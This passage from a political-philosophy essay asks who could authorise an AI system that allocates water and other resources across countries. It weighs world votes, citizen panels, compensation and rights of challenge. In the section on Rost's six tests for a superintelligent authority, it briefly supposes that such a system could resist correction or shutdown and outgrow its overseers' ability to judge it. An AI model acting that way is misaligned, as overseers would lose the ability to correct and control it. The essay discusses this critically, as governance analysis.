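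The draft treaty also promises countries in good standing "a fair share of newly-valuable resources". This is the closest the proposal comes to setting up an allocator, and the same members would presumably decide what was fair.

The proposal calls its founding group unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population. It defends the group by arguing that a small number of countries could agree quickly, that the United States would not join without a dominant share, and that one country might otherwise make all the decisions. It would make the arrangement temporary, with renegotiation within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. Intelsat is some evidence that this could work, because its members did renegotiate and capped the American share of votes at 40 per cent from 1973. But a country that controlled AGI might need much less cooperation than the United States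 needed for Intelsat, since, as Forethought notes, a global satellite network required ground stations in other countries.

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, would leave AGI development to one or more companies and encourage people and governments everywhere to buy their shares. Some shares could carry many more votes than others, and the country where a company was based would regulate it. Bostrom acknowledges that people in poorer countries would each have very little influence, but asks "compared to what?" If the United States nationalized AGI development, 95.8 per cent of humanity would have no ownership or influence. On a standard measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1, he puts nationalization at about 0.96 and world share ownership at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. Charities, religious organizations and governments could also buy shares for people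 who couldn't afford them.

Bostrom doubts that powerful governments and investors would support a project run by the United Nations, and he expects it would be slow to set up and hard to protect from spies. He says other international agreements could be built around the companies. He intends the model mainly for the period before superintelligence.

His comparison is a good reason to prefer open investment to a purely national project, if those are the realistic choices. It doesn't show that shareholders have the right to decide for people who own no shares. Investors authorize a company to use their money, and buying more shares doesn't give them a greater right to govern other people. Allocating votes by investment also differs from allocating them by how much a decision affects people, since those with little to invest may have the most to lose.

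Forethought's design gives people outside the founding group benefits and a chance to buy in, and Bostrom's gives almost anyone with savings a small vote. Under either design, a poor country could have a lot at stake and almost no say. If C managed to buy 1 per cent of the voting shares, and the project later took over the river, C would have 1 per cent of the votes on all of its water.

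## Could the whole world vote as one electorate?

People with money decide if votes come with shares, and governments decide if votes come with treaties. A world electorate would give every adult one vote, so a villager in C would have as much say as the largest investor in a project that had taken over her river. No adult could object to being excluded from the vote.

Both of the main principles lead toward a single world electorate. Goodin asked whose interests a decision might affect and ended up giving nearly everyone a vote. Abizadeh started from coercion, which he considered a narrower test, but border controls restrict everyone's movement, and Theuns (2021) notes in *Pluralist Democracy and Non-Ideal Democratic Legitimacy* that Abizadeh also takes the demos to be "all persons". Valentini (2014), in *No Global Demos, No Global Democracy?*, adds Eric Cavallero's example of international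 rules on contracts and investment. These rules help determine who owns what, and courts enforce them almost everywhere.

None of these authors discusses an allocator, but a global one would strengthen the case for a single world electorate. The philosopher Thomas Christiano, whose view Valentini examines, thinks equal votes are fair only among people who share a "common world", where decisions over time affect everyone about equally. He denies that countries share one, since some depend far more on trade than others. But if an allocator divided water, energy, food and income for everybody, it might fulfill Goodin's hope that unequal stakes balance out across many issues. The allocator could also provide some things that Song says only states now provide, such as common rules and a tribunal to settle disputes about them.

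But the founding vote has to happen before the allocator exists, when the voters don't yet share an institution. And sharing one wouldn't by itself give them the solidarity that Song also thinks democracy needs.

### "No global demos, no global democracy"

Sceptics often use this slogan, which grew out of arguments about the European Union. Valentini finds four claims in it. To defeat the ideal of global democracy, she says, a critic must show that it is undesirable, that it is impossible to achieve, or that pursuing it to the end would do too much moral harm. Its defenders don't have to prove that it will work. When slavery was widespread, nobody could have proved that a society without it was feasible, but abolition was still worth pursuing.

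The slogan could mean that global democracy is undesirable because no decision applies to everybody. Valentini answers that border controls, trade, finance and climate change already concern everybody. She grants Christiano that people's stakes differ, but would respond by adopting Brighouse and Fleurbaey's proposal to give people votes in proportion to their stakes. She concedes that people will disagree about stakes, but argues that some of this disagreement is unreasonable, since nobody can sensibly deny that Bangladeshis have more at stake in climate policy than Britons. She is right about Bangladesh, but the example wouldn't help much when an allocator has to choose between two farming districts.

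It could also mean that the world's people cannot yet run a democracy together, because they lack enough trust and common ground. Valentini agrees. She imagines a democratic climate organization that holds polluters responsible and therefore requires the United States to admit millions of refugees from Bangladesh and the Maldives. The United States would almost certainly refuse. She takes this to show only that the ideal is out of reach for now.

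The climate organization in her example fails because the United States can ignore it, but an allocator that controlled grain and electricity could enforce the result of a vote even if the losers rejected it. A global majority could then get its way without the trust that makes people willing to accept losing.

A bolder claim is that the world's people could never govern themselves together. Some critics say that human solidarity doesn't extend that far. Valentini replies that citizens of large democracies don't feel much solidarity with most of their compatriots either, and that a jobless Spaniard may feel closer to a jobless American than to a Spanish banker. Rawls, partly following Kant, thought only a despot could impose moral agreement on the whole world. Valentini answers that democracy needs agreement only on some fundamentals, and that Canada and India function despite deep differences,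 though she admits they are far smaller than the world. Dahl and Christiano worry that voters who can barely follow national politics could not follow global politics. Valentini responds that parties already digest information for voters at home, and that groups such as Greenpeace and Amnesty International do some of that work globally.

Her reply about solidarity seems the weakest of these when applied to an allocator. Strangers may need only modest trust to agree on trade rules, but an allocator that shared out income would require people in rich countries to give up some of theirs. Song's argument about solidarity is partly about this kind of redistribution.

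Finally, the slogan could mean that the route to global democracy would be too terrible. Valentini builds this argument from remarks by the philosopher Thomas Nagel. If people learn to govern together by struggling against a common despot, a global demos would first require a global despot. She replies that other routes exist. Fear of nuclear war might unite peoples, as Daniel Deudney suggests, or separate democratic bodies might develop for trade and the environment. But if a few governments switched on a worldwide allocator and promised a vote later, they would be taking the route through despotism that she hopes to avoid.

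### Can democracy start without a vote?

Goodin argued in 2010 that democracy within states began when rulers had to answer to a few people, and that this group then grew in stages. So nobody should expect global democracy to begin with universal suffrage, and an undemocratic start is less alarming than it might seem. Valentini reports Goodin's claim that once such a group starts to expand, it keeps growing and almost never shrinks.

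English history fits the pattern. In 1215 King John accepted limits on his power from a group of barons. The Reform Act of 1832 left roughly four in five men in England and Wales without a vote, and women did not get the vote on the same terms as men until 1928. But electorates sometimes shrink. In Louisiana, the number of registered Black voters fell from more than 130,000 in 1896 to under 1,500 in 1904, after the state rewrote its constitution to exclude them. Valentini also thinks predictions of inevitable progress are too speculative, although they suggest that global democracy is possible.

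In 2024 the United Nations found that only the seven G7 states belonged to all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, while a hundred states belonged to none, according to *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026). Chesterman complains that a book he is reviewing uses "we" more than 400 times, although the states and companies with power over AI have different interests.

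There is less reason to be confident that an allocator's electorate would widen. King John needed his barons' money and soldiers, and later governments needed taxes and conscripts, so excluded people had something to withhold. An allocator that already controlled food and power would need much less from the people it excluded. A mandate that began with a partial electorate would therefore need fixed dates for admitting everyone else, and a way to switch the allocator off if the founders missed those dates.

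### Could the world's voters hold it to account?

Theuns accepts that a world electorate would remove the question of whom to include, but he thinks it could not govern democratically. Officials are accountable when they have to tell citizens what they do, explain it and justify it. At world scale, he argues, citizens would know too little about what their government was doing to judge it, and a small elite would be more likely to run it. Someone could send each person only the information that concerned them, but would first have to decide whom each decision concerned, which is the boundary problem again.

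Size alone doesn't make accountability impossible. India had about 968 million registered voters in 2024, and the governing party still lost its majority in that year's election. A world electorate of nearly six billion adults would be about six times larger. An allocator could also publish all its records, so that a farmer could look up her district's water allocation without anyone first deciding that the information concerned her.

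Explanations would be harder, since a system that weighs billions of claims may not be able to give reasons the farmer can check. Voters also need an alternative to put in power. When Indians vote out a government, another party takes over the ministries, but a worldwide allocator might have no rival ready to take over the grid. Theuns's objection is therefore strongest against a single allocator with no working substitute.

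### Would large countries always win?

The seven most populous countries contain just over half the world's people, and India and China alone contain about 35 per cent. About one person in 15,000 lives in the Maldives. If worldwide votes decided whether the allocator should use scarce cement for sea walls on low islands or for housing in large cities, Maldivians could lose every time, however much the sea walls mattered to them.

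But people in a large country don't necessarily vote as a bloc. Valentini points out that members of the European Parliament have for some time voted by party rather than nationality. If voters worldwide split over whether the allocator should serve need or purchasing power, poor people in Brazil and Indonesia might vote together against richer people in both countries, and a small country's voters could be on the winning side as often as anyone else. Small countries are most at risk of being outvoted when a question divides people by where they live, as water and sea walls do. This is a reason to protect each country's basic share before putting the allocator's general aims to a world vote.

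Small countries could also have extra weight. In the European Parliament, Malta has 6 seats and Germany 96, so a Maltese resident has nearly ten times the representation of a German one. Doing the same worldwide would help the Maldives, but votes would no longer count equally, and that equality is much of a world electorate's appeal.

### Registers, campaigns and the question

A world vote would need a list of voters, but some 800 million people have no official proof of identity. India's 2024 election took six weeks and more than a million polling stations, with one electoral commission in charge, and no body has that authority over the whole world.

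Voters would also need to hear both sides. If the allocator's builders owned the chatbots that people used to ask about it, or if opponents risked prison, the vote could be worthless even with an accurate count. The wording of the question matters too. Before the 2016 referendum, Britain's Electoral Commission advised against a yes-or-no question about remaining in the European Union because it might favour one side. For a world vote, a body that the allocator's founders didn't appoint would need to test the question for similar bias in hundreds of languages.

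In 1999 the United Nations organized a ballot under difficult conditions in East Timor, which Indonesia then occupied. About 98 per cent of registered voters took part, and 78.5 per cent rejected autonomy within Indonesia, which opened the way to independence. Militias backed by Indonesia's army killed more than a thousand people that year. The ballot took place only because Indonesia's government had agreed to it, and many governments would not agree to a free vote on an AI allocator.

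Suppose governments that rule 30 per cent of the world's adults ban the vote. If everyone else takes part and 60 per cent say yes, the yes voters make up 42 per cent of the world's adults, so nobody can claim a majority of humanity. To be sure of one, the yes side would need more than 71 per cent of the ballots. Counting absent people as no votes would stop the founders from benefiting from their absence. But it would also help dictators, who could block any proposal by banning the vote if they ruled half the world's adults.

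Letting those governments vote for their people would be no better than letting C's generals ratify for theirs. The least bad course may be to describe the result as the decision of only the people who could vote, and to keep everyone else's supplies out of the allocator's control until they could vote too. For a worldwide allocator, that exemption might cover much of what it had to allocate.

### What organizations have tried on AI

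Companies have already asked people in many countries about AI, though on a much smaller scale than a world vote. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore describes several of these exercises, and the table lists their sizes. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which worked with Meta on the 2022 forum, normally recruits random samples that resemble the public.

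| Exercise | People who took part | How organizers found them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023, on principles for an AI model | About 1,000 Americans | Roughly representative sample of the US public |
| Meta, 2022, on harassment in virtual reality | Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries | Samples meant to resemble the public |
| Meta, 2023 and 2024, on generative AI | More than 1,000 each time, from several countries | Samples meant to resemble the public |
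| Anthropic, 2025, on how people use AI and what they hope for | Nearly 81,000 people in 159 countries | Users of Anthropic's own model, Claude |

The largest exercise covered the most countries but reached only people who already used the product. A hundred people chosen by lottery may represent humanity better. In 2021, the Global Assembly on the climate crisis used a lottery weighted by population to choose 100 locations, and local organizations then recruited candidates near each one for a second lottery.

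None of these exercises transferred much power. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) grades democratic processes from level 0 to level 5. At level 1, an organization asks for recommendations and interprets them as it likes. At level 2, it must carry out the result unless it uses a veto that it defined in advance, and from level 3 up, the result is binding. Anthropic's 2023 exercise looks like level 1. The participants' principles shaped a research model, and the company used one of those principles in training a model it released.

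Landemore wants the companies behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI to use these chatbots to consult hundreds of millions of people and produce a draft constitution for AI within months. People would then debate the draft with one another online, helped by AI facilitators. Citizens' assemblies in every country, ideally with referendums, would feed into a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the draft.

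She acknowledges that AI models may distort what people tell them. *The Economist* compared 25 leading models with surveys of people in 88 countries and found that the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's. And more than two billion people are offline, perhaps including the villager whose only drinking water is the river.

### Whose buy-in, and whose consent?

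On 22 October 2025, public figures signed a statement organized by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The ban would not be lifted before most scientists agree that superintelligence can be built safely and controlled, and the project has "strong public buy-in".

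The statement does not specify which public. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) supports it with a poll taken only in the United States, in which 64 per cent wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable, and 5 per cent supported the unregulated status quo. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, said that AI developers hadn't asked humanity whether this was acceptable, and added, "We did". Americans make up about 4 per cent of humanity. If their buy-in were enough, they would be in the same position towards everyone else as the voters of A and B are towards C.

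Buy-in is also weaker than authorization. The engineer's allocator saved the farmers' crop, and they might strongly support it in a poll, but that support would not give it any right to their reservoir.

Some writers go further and ask for the consent of humanity. Rost (2026), in *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance*, reports that prominent researchers regard building superintelligence without "explicit humanity-wide consent" as an impermissible imposition. He cites Aguirre and a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Rost gives Aguirre's essay a subtitle that calls superintelligence without humanity's consent theft. But the published subtitle of *Keep the Future Human* (2023) is about closing the gates to such systems, and the essay is presented as an argument for closing them. The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's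 book is a warning of death. Danger and lack of consent are separate objections. If engineers proved that a superintelligence was safe, the first would no longer apply, but people could still object that nobody had asked them.

A signatory's post, *The perpetual technological cage*, argues from fairness that without a global consensus, everyone would share the risks of superintelligence but not the gains. That is a good argument for including everyone, but it leaves open what would count as humanity's consent. If every person must agree, one refusal would block the project, so nothing on this scale could go ahead. If a majority of the world's adults is enough, 51 per cent could impose the risk on the rest. If every people must approve, the problem of holdouts in joint ratification returns.

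### Why a sample can only advise

A well-chosen sample of 1,000 people can usually predict the result of a vote to within about three percentage points. But predicting that people would agree doesn't mean they have agreed. If researchers in C correctly forecast that nine in ten voters would refuse the allocator, C would still not have refused it. People outside a sample have done nothing that could bind them, and they can't vote its members out. Ovadya and colleagues also note that each process starts with a remit and a population, so whoever commissions it normally decides what to ask and who counts as the public. Even a binding panel would get its authority from that choice.

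A defender of samples could answer that everyone in the population has an equal chance of selection, which is a kind of political equality. One vote among six billion gives a person almost no influence, while a panel member has time to learn about the question and a real chance to change the answer. Juries also bind people who never chose them, but a jury gets its authority from a legal system that existed before the trial, and no such system gives authority to a global panel on AI.

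Landemore has the best reply. She concedes that a document drawn from an unrepresentative part of humanity would have limited legitimacy. But she points out that men wrote most early democratic constitutions and left women out, and that later generations kept those constitutions and corrected the exclusion. She compares her proposed constitution to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners have invoked for decades.

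Her comparison works for a declaration, since people who reject it can argue against it while it slowly gains or loses support. An allocator's gates would move on the first day, whether or not people had accepted it. A constitution that nobody had voted for might reasonably guide what companies teach their chatbots, but it would be a poor basis for controlling people's food.

A sample of the world's people could still write the question for a global vote. In 2004 British Columbia chose 160 citizens, largely by lot, to design a new voting system, and put their proposal to a referendum the next year. It won 57.7 per cent, short of the 60 per cent it needed, so the province kept its old system. A global panel could draft an AI allocator's mandate in the same way, so that the people who built the system would not also write the question put to voters.

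## What can be required if no electorate is clearly right?

A panel of citizens could draft the allocator's mandate, but someone would still have to decide who votes on the draft. A vote of A and B leaves out C, C can be outvoted in a vote of the whole basin, and a free worldwide vote isn't possible at present. Valentini thinks theorists were wrong to look for one rule that would pick the right voters for every decision.

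She asks who should make a decision, how they should make it, and what they should decide. When a university hires a lecturer, the whole department might choose, or a small committee, perhaps with outside experts. Whoever chooses should weigh each candidate's research and teaching, and the right choice is the best candidate. A vote of the whole department gives more people a sense of ownership, but in a large and quarrelsome department it may end in stalemate. So different universities can sensibly give the choice to different people.

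Valentini treats democracy in the same way. She uses the word for a family of institutions with universal suffrage, free elections and roughly majority rule. People have good reason to adopt these institutions where they serve values such as equality, self-determination, peace and basic rights. In a country with deep divisions and little trust, they could damage those values. So democracy is one justified way to settle who should decide, but sometimes another is better.

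On this view, neither the all-affected nor the all-subjected principle can settle the electorate in general. Nozick's suitors are a problem for the first, and a teacher who sets an exam without asking her pupils is a problem for the second. Valentini also doubts that being given a vote is enough to bind someone to the result. Suppose some neighbours hold a referendum on beautifying their street. They give a vote to a resident who never asked for the scheme, she doesn't use it, and an expensive plan wins. Most people would say she doesn't have to pay. By the same reasoning, A and B could not bind C just by sending it 20 million ballot papers.

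### When the values conflict

Valentini doesn't discuss AI, and an AI that allocates water is a hard test for her view. Suppose the upstream reservoir is only a third full in April. If relieving need matters most, doctors and hydrologists could give households priority without a vote. If B's army has threatened to seize the reservoir's gates, security may require the three governments to settle the allocation quickly among themselves. Independence for C would support a fixed release that C divides as it likes, while equality would support a vote of all 100 million people in the basin. But C's government might favour its rich growers over a dry village, and a basin-wide vote might favour A and B over C.

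Unlike a university, whose purpose most of its members accept, an allocator has no purpose until someone writes its mandate. A, B and C may disagree about whether it exists to relieve need or to keep the peace. Someone must then decide which values come first, which again raises the question of who decides.

One of Valentini's arguments does help C. To explain what was wrong with leaving her out of the Brexit vote, she appeals to a rule about contracts. If some parties want to change the terms, they should either include everyone in the change or leave the rights and duties of those they exclude as they were. C's villagers settled by the river on the understanding that it would keep flowing, so the rule would protect even those who contribute nothing to the river's upkeep. But a rule that protects expectations also protects a rich grower who has always taken more than his share.

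Her distinction between who decides and how they decide also helps. A hiring committee shouldn't give someone a job because he needs the money, but an allocator of water should consider need. So even people with no vote can complain if the allocator ignores their need.

### Limits on the allocator

A rice farmer in C might earn 1,500 euros from each of her ten hectares in a normal year. The allocator's plan would cut her water by a fifth, leaving two hectares dry, and she would have no vote on it.

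Ben Saunders argues in *Defining the demos* (2012) that any group may run its affairs together for mutual benefit, just as a person may run their own life, provided it doesn't injure outsiders. Who belongs to the group is then arbitrary from a democratic point of view, and outsiders need a vote only if the group can't avoid injuring them. A and B could keep their allocator, but it couldn't interfere with the farmer's water.

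The farmer would get water for all ten hectares without attending a meeting. But someone has to decide what counts as an injury. If the river naturally drops by a third and the allocator shares the loss evenly, perhaps the allocator has injured nobody. In a severe drought, every schedule may leave somebody with less than they had a right to expect. Saunders's exception would then seem to give the farmer a claim to vote just when the river is lowest. The three countries would find it easier to agree on drought rules in a wet year.

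She would need limits even if she had a vote. Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, argues that an ideal democracy could let everyone vote but would still have to restrict what they could vote on. Terry Macdonald (2017) notes that writers on democratic boundaries have looked almost entirely at who the members are rather than at what public power should cover.

### Narrower powers and compensation

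Goodin admitted that giving everyone a vote on everything was "wildly impractical". His second-best options in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* are to narrow the electorate's powers or to compensate outsiders.

Narrower powers would stop the allocator from deciding how much water C gets, but C's protection in a dry year would depend on whether it was guaranteed a fixed amount or a share of the flow. Suppose the river normally carries 100 units, of which C receives 15, and in a dry year it carries 70. If C has a right to 15 units, the farmer loses nothing, and everyone else shares 55 units instead of 85. If C has a right to 15 per cent, it receives 10.5 units, and if it spreads the loss evenly, the farmer has no water for three of her hectares.

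If compensation is required, the allocator could take the water for two hectares, but A and B would have to pay her 3,000 euros a year. If the water would earn an orchard in A 5,000 euros, A could pay her and still gain. If it would earn only 2,000, A would do better to leave it in the river. The duty to pay makes A and B take account of her loss, even though they never ask her opinion.

It is still a forced sale, because she can't refuse the money and keep the water. The labourers who would have harvested those two hectares lose their wages and may receive nothing. Compensation is also better at replacing lost income than at protecting survival, since money helps a village without drinking water only if someone nearby will sell it water.

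### Challenging decisions

The farmer might ask for a seat on the river authority's board. *The All-Affected Principle and Global Political Legitimacy* (2024), which defends what it calls "democratic realism", gives a reason to doubt that this would help much. People gain power from a body only if it is equipped to serve their interests and enough other participants share those interests. For example, when companies consult local communities about pollution, the result is often little more than public relations, because the companies aren't set up to serve most of those communities' interests.

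The chapter recommends starting with institutions that already have some power and opening them to the people they could help. Its main example is land disputes between palm-oil companies and local communities, which involve national governments, an industry roundtable and a complaints office at the World Bank Group. It also suggests that states open their courts to foreigners. If A and B had borrowed from a development bank to build the gates, the farmer might complain to that bank, or she might sue in A's courts. An official would have to hear her case, and she might get an order restoring her water. But a lawsuit can take years, which may be too slow to save rice seedlings that can die within weeks.

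Letting people interrupt the allocator would work faster. *Democracy as a Governance Algorithm* argues that once living conditions are above a set floor, people should be able to interrupt and reconfigure the system that governs them, and that this takes priority over giving standing to new groups. The farmer's complaint could suspend the cut until a person had checked it. Water that stays in her fields can't go to someone else's, so the authority would need a reserve for disputed cases.

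The chapter concedes that democratic realism can strengthen an unjust institution, because opening it to complaints can make people accept it more readily. If the river authority handled the farmer's complaints politely, A and B could cite this as proof that the whole scheme was fair.

### A right to leave

The farmer could also have a right to leave the scheme. If the allocator supplied her electricity, she could buy solar panels and disconnect. But if it is the only supplier of river water, leaving could mean giving up her farm.

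Leaving also puts pressure on a supplier only if the supplier loses something. A shop loses money when a customer leaves, but an allocator that is short of water has one fewer claim to meet when a farmer does. Like a country's opt-out, a farmer's right to leave would protect her only if she kept her share of the water, as a fixed delivery in the weeks when rice needs it. The more farmers left with their shares, the less water the allocator could move around in a drought. A and B would therefore have a reason to keep farmers content, but also a reason to resist granting the right.

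### Can an AI system have authority at all?

These substitutes limit the allocator's power but don't show that it has a right to it. Erman and Furendal (2023), in *On the Normative Importance of the Distinction*, address that right by separating governance *of* AI, such as the European Union's AI Act, from governance *by* AI, such as an automated decision on welfare benefits. Good results are not enough to make either one legitimate, because there must also be a chain from the people concerned to whoever decides.

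Citizens directly authorize a parliament by electing it, and the parliament can then give an agency a narrower mandate. Erman and Furendal think an AI system could perhaps hold such a mandate, but they find it hard to defend the idea that it could replace the parliament. They argue that letting voters authorize an AI system just as they authorize members of parliament would assume the agenda is already set, while a political community should work out its aims together.

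On this account, an allocator with fixed aims and strict limits could hold a mandate from the parliaments of A and B, but one that chose its own aims could not. Neither would have a chain of authorization that reaches C. Erman and Furendal apply the same test to companies in *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*. A technology firm can make AI governance more open and accountable, but it can't decide on other people's behalf, because nobody has authorized it to.

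Their account still needs an electorate at the start of the chain. In some passages of the 2023 essay they say that the people affected should take part, and in others that the people bound by the rules should. The difference could decide whether the farmer has a say, because an allocator that only closes gates affects her without giving her a rule to obey. Erman and Furendal (2025) say in *The Democratic Challenges Facing the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that who should take part depends on why we value democracy, a view close to Valentini's.

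*Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) argues that consent, public reason and democratic authorization, the usual tests of a state's legitimacy, are poorly suited to automated decision systems. It also argues that people often mistake accuracy, fairness or public acceptance for legitimacy.

### Six tests of a superintelligent authority

Rost considers a more extreme case than a river allocator. In an April 2026 preprint, he imagines an AI system far more capable than any human institution, with authority over one limited subject, such as checking whether states keep a treaty. He assumes the system at least tries to carry out its mandate. Human institutions may suspend or dissolve it, and they must renew its mandate regularly. Rost tests this arrangement against six conditions and, on each, compares it with a human institution.

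| Condition | Human comparison | Problem with the superintelligent authority | Rost's classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Risk scores in US criminal sentencing | People can't follow its reasons | Structural, needs new theory |
| Accountability | Central banks | Overseers can't judge its work | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility (it accepts correction and shutdown) | Roman dictators | It could resist if it chose to | Depends on technical progress, but disputed |
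| Non-domination | European Commission | It could interfere with people at will | Structural, needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity (decisions stay at the lowest level that can handle them) | National parliaments' objections to EU laws | Its success attracts new powers | Structural, better design may help |
| Resilience | Financial regulation after 2008 | Everything depends on one system | Structural, better design may help |

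He finds failures in legitimacy, non-domination, subsidiarity and resilience that come from the arrangement itself, so better engineering would not remove them.

Legitimacy fails because Rost requires people to be able to judge the reasons for a decision. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges use a risk score whose developer kept its workings secret, as long as they received warnings about its limits. Publishing the formula would have ended the secrecy, but publishing everything won't help if a system reasons in ways no human mind can follow. Non-domination fails because the system's power over people comes from the gap in ability itself, which new officials or better oversight rules would not close.

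Subsidiarity fails more slowly. Legislatures give the system more tasks when it does well, or approve afterwards when it exceeds its mandate in a crisis. The limits of its subject are also unclear. A system that allocates river water, for example, would soon have reasons to control the power stations that use the same dams. Rost thinks firm legal limits and independent judges might slow this expansion. He suggests that several systems checking one another might fix the lack of resilience.

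Accountability could improve if researchers learned to interpret such systems, but Rost thinks a superintelligent authority would pose an unusual danger. A central bank may explain its decisions badly, but parliament can still question it and replace its governor. With a superintelligent authority, explanation, questioning and punishment would all weaken together, because each relies on overseers who can judge the work for themselves.

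An obvious objection is that a superintelligence was bound to fail Rost's test, because he takes the conditions from democratic theory and defines a superintelligence as beyond human understanding. He replies that human institutions get mixed results on the same conditions, which shows that the test can tell those institutions apart but not that it is fair to a superintelligence. His better reply grants the point and asks whether each failure reveals a fault in the system or a limit of the theory. The result also depends on how far the system's abilities exceed those of humans. An allocator that schedules gates may be no harder to oversee than a central bank, in which case most of these failures would be milder.

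The preprint also exposes a weakness in the protections offered to the farmer instead of a vote. A judge deciding whether the allocator injured her, an official pricing her loss and a reviewer hearing her complaint all need to know what would have happened under another schedule. If they all rely on the allocator's own forecasts, one error could defeat all three protections. A fixed flow is safer because C can check it with a gauge at its border. Rost similarly suggests that such a system should handle only matters that people can judge by their outcomes.

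### Protection without a say

The main objection to all these substitutes is that other people decide what the farmer needs. Robert Dahl called rule by those who supposedly know better "guardianship", and argued that no identifiable group had shown the necessary competence. Rost points out that a superintelligence might have the knowledge, in which case opponents of guardianship would need a reason other than the guardians' ignorance.

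A guardian might defend ten hectares of rice when the farmer would rather grow millet on six and let the rest return to marsh. The guardian may also be accountable to someone other than the farmer. Tallberg and colleagues describe two automated systems that failed badly. Australia had to withdraw 400,000 wrongly issued welfare debts. In the Netherlands, mistaken demands to repay child benefits pushed tens of thousands of families into poverty, and the government eventually resigned. Elections did not prevent either failure, but both governments had to face an electorate that included many of the people they had harmed. Country A's ministers would never have to face the farmer's electorate.

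The best reply extends Stilz's point about outvoted minorities to argue that a vote might do even less for the farmer. C's 20 million voters would be a third of one per cent of a world electorate of six billion. Valentini doubts that taking part in a vote gives the losing side much control over their lives. She thinks voting is more likely to express their equal status and give them a sense that the decision is partly theirs. Those things matter, but in a drought the farmer might reasonably prefer a guaranteed flow of water to both.

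How well the guarantee protects her depends on the rule for changing it, though. If A and B can lower the flow whenever they like, she has only their promise. If they need C's agreement, she has a say as one of 20 million people who mostly want the same thing from the river, which is worth more to her than one vote in six billion. She wouldn't need to vote on the daily schedule. Valentini's rule about contracts supports this arrangement, since it would let A and B run the allocator without C as long as C's rights didn't change.

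This works less well if C is ruled by generals who would sell the water. An outside monitor could then watch the gauge and object on the farmers' behalf. Erman and Furendal cite the International Committee of the Red Cross as a precedent. It has a mandate under the Geneva Conventions to monitor how states apply the laws of war. Its authority comes from the states that signed, and the prisoners it visits do not choose its delegates. A river monitor would likewise be a guardian the farmers had not chosen, and they would need one until they could vote at home.
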